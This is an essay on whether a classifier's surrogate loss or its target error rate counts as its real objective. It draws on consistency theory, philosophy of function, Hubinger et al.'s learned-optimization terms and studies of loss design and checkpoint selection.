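If a loss counts as the real objective whenever minimizing the surrogate also minimizes it, then the surrogate qualifies at least as well as the target. Minimizing the surrogate minimizes the surrogate by definition, without a theorem or any assumption about the model class. This premise therefore cannot show that the target is the objective and the surrogate is not.

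Consistency also doesn't single out one target, since the logistic loss is consistent for the error rate under every ratio of misclassification costs. The target may not even be one that anybody had in mind. People had used the Crammer–Singer loss for years to train classifiers that name a class for every input before it was found to be consistent for classification with an option to abstain. If we say that a procedure has all these objectives at once, the error rate is only one of them.

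The weaker claim that consistency is evidence about the intended objective is more plausible. A designer who wants few mistakes has a reason to prefer a consistent surrogate, so choosing one is evidence of that aim. The strength of the evidence depends on the loss. The hinge loss suits few other targets because its minimizer shows only which label is more probable, so a designer who wanted probabilities would have no reason to choose it. Choosing the logistic loss is weaker evidence, because it suits a designer who wants probabilities as well as it suits one who wants labels.

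Consistency isn't necessary for having the target as an aim either. Someone who chooses an inconsistent surrogate because it gives higher accuracy, as the Crammer–Singer loss did for linear classifiers in Long and Servedio's experiment, still has accuracy as an aim. Support vector machines date from 1995, several years before anyone proved that the hinge loss is consistent, and people who used them to reduce mistakes in those years already had that aim.

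### Effects and functions

Philosophers who study biological functions have a well-known counterexample to the reliability premise. A heart reliably makes a beating sound, but that is not its function. According to *Function and Teleology*, natural selection favored hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping helps explain why creatures with hearts exist today, while the sound does not. Similarly, the function of windshield wipers is to remove water because that is why manufacturers put them on cars.

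These are backward-looking accounts, which define a trait's function by the effects that led to the trait's selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* contrasts them with forward-looking accounts, which use the effects that a trait is disposed to have. Even on a forward-looking account, a reliable effect is a function only if it helps to maintain the trait.

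The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that illustrates the same distinction for selection. As *From Toys to Games* explains, it contains balls of different sizes and colors, and platforms with holes in them. The lower platforms have narrower holes, so only the smallest balls get all the way down. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they do so because of their size. This is selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small ones.

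Gradient descent on a consistent surrogate resembles this toy. Each step depends on the surrogate loss, not the error rate, even if the error rate falls as a result. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the backward-looking account to language models, on which the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimizing the training loss. It also notes that mutations in evolution are random, while training moves the weights in the direction of lower loss. This difference ties the weights even more closely to the surrogate.

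But people also select losses. Suppose a team tries the hinge and exponential losses and keeps the one that gives fewer mistakes on validation data. Low error then explains why the team uses this loss, just as removing water explains why cars have wipers. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* describes the backward-looking definition of function as the usual one in theories that explain mental representation through function. By that definition, the weights have the function of lowering the surrogate, and the loss has the function of lowering the error rate. These claims don't conflict, because the weights and the loss went through different selection processes.

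Neither claim relies on consistency, since an inconsistent loss that the team had kept for the same reason would have the same function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers several possible sources of an AI system's purpose, including its designers' intentions and whatever promotes the system's own survival, but not a theorem about minimizers. It calls the right answer far from obvious.

### What the training algorithm searches for

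Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer in a way that rules out the reliability premise. An optimizer is a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Bringing about a good result isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

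A training algorithm is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through possible parameters, and the function it represents is the surrogate. Hubinger and colleagues call this function the base objective. They distinguish it from a system's purpose, which is what something else optimized the system to do. In their example, training optimizes an image classifier for low classification error, although the classifier usually doesn't optimize anything itself. If low error here means few mistakes, the classifier's purpose is the target even though the training algorithm's objective is the surrogate.

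In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explains why he prefers a definition based on internal structure. He wants to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, which is difficult without knowing what an optimizer looks like. The alternative is to treat a system as having whatever goal best predicts its behavior, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This approach corresponds to the explanatory objective. It gives the target a better chance of counting as the real objective, because it ignores how the algorithm works inside.

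A small example shows how well the target works as an explanation. A linear classifier has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no constant term. It is trained on two examples, one with features (1, 0) and label +1, and one with features (0, −3) and label −1. Their margins are w₁ and 3w₂. We start with both weights at zero and take very small gradient steps on the logistic loss.

The weights first move in the direction (1, 3), which classifies both examples correctly, so the training error is zero after one step. But the weights keep growing because the logistic loss is still positive, and their direction gradually turns towards (3, 1). A new example with features (1, −1) and label +1 has the score w₁ − w₂. This score is negative at first, so the prediction is wrong. It becomes positive once the average training loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.17.

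Low training error doesn't explain why the weights keep changing after the first step. Low error on new data doesn't explain it either. Further training corrected the new example, but that example had no influence on the computation, and if its label had been −1, the same steps would have turned a right prediction into a wrong one. With either label, we can predict the whole path of the weights by assuming that training minimizes the surrogate. The target is good enough if we only want to predict that the error rate will probably fall.

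*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves a general version of this behavior. When a linear classifier can label all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic or a similar loss slowly turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin, which is (3, 1) in the example. Further training can therefore be worthwhile long after the training error reaches zero. But the paper recommends using the validation error rate, rather than the validation logistic loss, to decide when to stop, so it explains the updates by the surrogate and judges the classifier by the target.

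Hubinger and colleagues call the difference between the base objective and the designers' intended goal the outer alignment problem. In these terms, a consistency theorem gives conditions under which the difference does no harm at the surrogate's minimum. The two functions remain different, and away from the minimum they may rank classifiers differently.

Alex Turner questions whether a loss needs to express what we want. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes his argument against a common strategy, which is to capture what we want very closely in a loss, train an AI on it and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner holds that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Classification partly supports his view of the first step. The logistic loss is a poor description of what a hospital wants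 from a diagnosis, because it rewards extra confidence in correct answers, but training on it can still produce the classifier the hospital wants.

### Is the loss part of the problem?

A better defence of calling the target the real objective doesn't need the reliability premise. It starts from the view that a loss is part of the problem. A hospital that wants few wrong diagnoses has specified a loss before anyone chooses a method. The hinge and logistic losses are part of the method, used because they are a convenient way to reduce wrong diagnoses.

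The machine-learning researcher John Langford takes this position in his blog post *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification*. He calls surrogates proxy losses and holds that the best one depends on the loss "imposed by the world". For the error rate, he prefers the hinge loss to the squared loss because the hinge loss gives a linear bound on excess error. That comparison assumes the error rate is already the aim.

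Bartlett and colleagues make the same assumption. For them, consistency provides "reassurance" that someone who minimizes a surrogate can still find a function that reaches the Bayes risk. This reassures people who are already searching for such a function, but it does not show that everyone who minimizes the surrogate is searching for one.

This defence concerns the intended objective, and it works when the designers do want a low error rate. A low error rate is then the intended objective because they want it, and it would be even without the theorem. The theorem supports their choice of the surrogate as a way to achieve it.

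Sometimes, though, the surrogate loss is itself the real objective. Langford notes in *Loss Function Semantics* (2007) that minimizing the log loss means minimizing the length of a description of the labels. Suppose a clinic sends diagnoses to a laboratory that already knows each patient's symptoms. If the clinic uses an efficient code based on a model's probabilities, the average number of bits per patient is close to the model's logistic risk divided by ln 2.

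| Model in the patient example | Error rate | Bits per patient |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 18% | 0.63 |
| The same scores multiplied by five | 18% | 1.69 |
| No model, one bit for each diagnosis | – | 1.00 |

Someone who only needs labels has no reason to prefer either model, but for the clinic that pays for every bit, the overconfident model is worse than having no model. The logistic loss is Bayes-consistent for the error rate in both cases, so we cannot use consistency to determine which case we are in.

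Designers can also build their priorities into the surrogate. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the loss as a formal statement of the learning goal, so different losses may correspond to different goals. Its example is a loss that penalizes harmful errors more heavily in a safety-critical component. Such a loss expresses part of the intended objective, even if its exact shape was chosen only for convenience.

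### Translating an aim into a loss

Langford's 2007 post lists what minimizing some common losses gives, such as the mean for squared loss and the median for absolute loss. A commenter objects that this is backwards, because a loss is the negative of the user's utility and should come first. Langford replies that newcomers to machine learning often struggle to specify their loss, so a list of losses with known meanings helps them.

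Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007), in *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, argue that this difficulty isn't confined to beginners. They describe choosing a loss as translating an informal aim into mathematics. We can't calculate which loss is best, because we would need another loss to compare them. They accept that the choice is partly subjective, in the sense that well-informed experts may reasonably differ.

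They also separate losses that measure the quality of a prediction from losses that define a method. Some colleagues had suggested to them that the negative log-likelihood, which is the log loss of a statistical model, is the "true" loss for that model. Hennig and Kutlukaya call this a confusion of the two uses. In their simulation, the task is to predict a value from an exponential distribution with a small absolute error. The best prediction is the median, which is ln 2 times the mean. They compare two methods on 10,000 samples of 20 observations:

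- The sample median minimizes the absolute error on the sample.
- The maximum-likelihood method minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which here means multiplying the sample mean by ln 2.

The maximum-likelihood method was better in 6,098 of the samples. Someone whose only aim is a small absolute error therefore has a reason to minimize a different loss. The method's advantage depends on the data coming from an exponential distribution. Hennig and Kutlukaya expect the sample median to be more reliable when the distribution is unknown.

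Hennig and Kutlukaya's main case study comes from a confidential business project, which they retell as a story about a restaurant chain while keeping the real rankings of the methods. The chain wanted to predict the turnover of new branches from data on 154 existing ones. Hennig and Kutlukaya compared five regression methods by predicting each existing branch's turnover from the data on the others. They first considered squared and absolute error, but then reasoned that managers would notice a badly wrong prediction within months and react, so it hardly matters exactly how wrong it was. They therefore designed a loss that grows with the square of the relative error up to a cut-off and stays constant beyond it.

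| Standard of judgement | Best of the five methods | Place of least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Huber's method | 2 |
| Absolute error | MM-estimator | 4 |
| Bounded, cut-off at 10% | Huber's method | 3 |
| Bounded, cut-off at 20% | MM-estimator | 5 |

Huber's method and the MM-estimator are both less sensitive to outliers than least squares. Least squares minimizes the squared error on the data it is fitted to, but Huber's method had a lower squared error on branches left out of the fit. Minimizing an objective on a sample may therefore not be the best way to do well on the standard used to judge the result, even when both have the same formula.

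The company chose the 10% cut-off itself and regarded predictions with larger errors as "essentially useless". By that standard, every method gave useful predictions for fewer than a third of the branches. The company then raised the cut-off to 20%. Hennig and Kutlukaya allow that it may have failed to communicate its real tolerance at first or may have changed its mind, and they warn against changing a loss without an urgent reason. Either way, the target was not a fact the statisticians could simply observe.

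### How the target acts on training

The target, the error rate, has no useful gradient, but it can still affect which classifier people end up with. Training usually produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and someone has to choose one. They may choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on validation data.

This also changes which objectives are computed. Choosing the best of 200 checkpoints by their error rates is a search that explicitly optimizes the target. Gradient descent optimizes the surrogate, so whether training also optimizes the target depends on whether we count the choice of checkpoint as part of training. The target's influence is still narrow, because this choice can pass on at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information from the validation data, while the surrogate's gradient affects every parameter at every step.

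The criterion designers use to select a model is also evidence of what they want. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), validation loss was lowest after one epoch of fine-tuning on example answers and then got worse. The team kept training because more epochs improved both human preference ratings and the scores of a reward model, and they chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score. If their aim had been a low validation loss, they would have stopped after one epoch.

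This evidence can mislead, because a criterion may be only a means to another goal. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied the training loss, the validation criterion and the target metric separately. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and ResNet-50 on two image datasets. For each run, they measured how far the selected checkpoint fell short of the best test result of any checkpoint, as a share of that best result. They did this once with the full run available and once with training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement in the criterion.

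For networks trained with cross-entropy, the table gives the shortfall that only 5% of runs exceeded. Macro-F1 measures accuracy with equal weight on every class.

| Data and target | When training ends | Selected by cross-entropy | Selected by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | Full run | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Tabular, accuracy | Early stopping | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Full run | 31.2% | 17.1% |
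| Tabular, macro-F1 | Early stopping | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | Full run | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Images, accuracy | Early stopping | 18.3% | 3.0% |

When the full run is available, selecting by the target works better in every row. When the criterion also determines when training stops, cross-entropy works better on the tabular data, probably because accuracy changes in jumps. The smallest dataset leaves 135 examples for validation, so accuracy can change only in steps of 0.74 percentage points. It may stay the same for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, which ends training too early. Cross-entropy reflects small improvements that do not yet change any label.

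Someone who cares only about accuracy may therefore have a good reason to use cross-entropy to decide when to stop training. The results vary between settings, and Apicella and colleagues found no stopping criterion that was best in all of them.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar case for language models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The models with the best scores after fine-tuning usually weren't the best after reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out examples was a useful predictor of how much reinforcement learning would improve a model. A team that wants high final scores should therefore consider this loss when choosing a fine-tuned model, even if it doesn't value a low loss in itself. To identify the intended objective, we need to know why a team uses a criterion as well as which one.

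### Which loss gives way?

Better evidence comes from what designers change when the surrogate and the target disagree. If they keep the target and change the surrogate, they are treating the surrogate as a means to the target.

Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, automate this. For classification, they start from a form of cross-entropy in which an adjustable parameter for each pair of classes changes how the loss treats confusion between them. During training, a controller repeatedly raises, lowers or keeps each parameter. It receives a reward of +1 if the validation metric then improves and −1 if it gets worse, and it learns from these rewards which changes help. The network's weights still follow the gradient of the adjusted loss, but the metric now influences that loss during training, rather than only being used to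 choose among finished checkpoints.

Researchers in other fields also keep the evaluation metric and change the loss when the two disagree. Survival models predict how long patients will live, and researchers commonly judge them by how well they rank patients. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) keeps this standard and redesigns the loss to fit it. It also measures how much ranking quality drops when a model is selected by the loss. *EvoMU* (2026) concerns unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. A language model proposes new losses, and the system trains with each one and uses standard unlearning metrics to choose which to develop further.

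Such a search estimates its metric from limited data. *EvoRank* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the losses of a ranking system and found that the new losses did not transfer. The possible gains were smaller than the noise in any evaluation fast enough to run inside the search. Giving the language model information about each candidate's training gradients did not change how much transferred, but a larger evaluation set tripled it. For comparison, an error rate of 20% measured on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A search that compares many losses on such a sample may mostly select losses that scored well by chance, even when its designers have the right target in mind.

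Designers sometimes change the metric instead, as the restaurant company did. *Choice of Metrics*, another post on Langford's blog, describes a prediction contest that ranked entries by log loss. One entry would have won, but it received a terrible score because it gave a wrong answer with very high confidence on a single example. The post argues that the metric was as much at fault as the entry, because a single mistake in the real world often does limited harm.

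Log loss was the official metric in that contest, and the post criticized it out of concern for the consequences of mistakes in actual use. The post admits that these consequences may be unknown, and that experiment may be the only way to find them out. Designers can therefore have an intended objective that differs from both the surrogate and the metric they report, and that nobody has yet written down as a loss.
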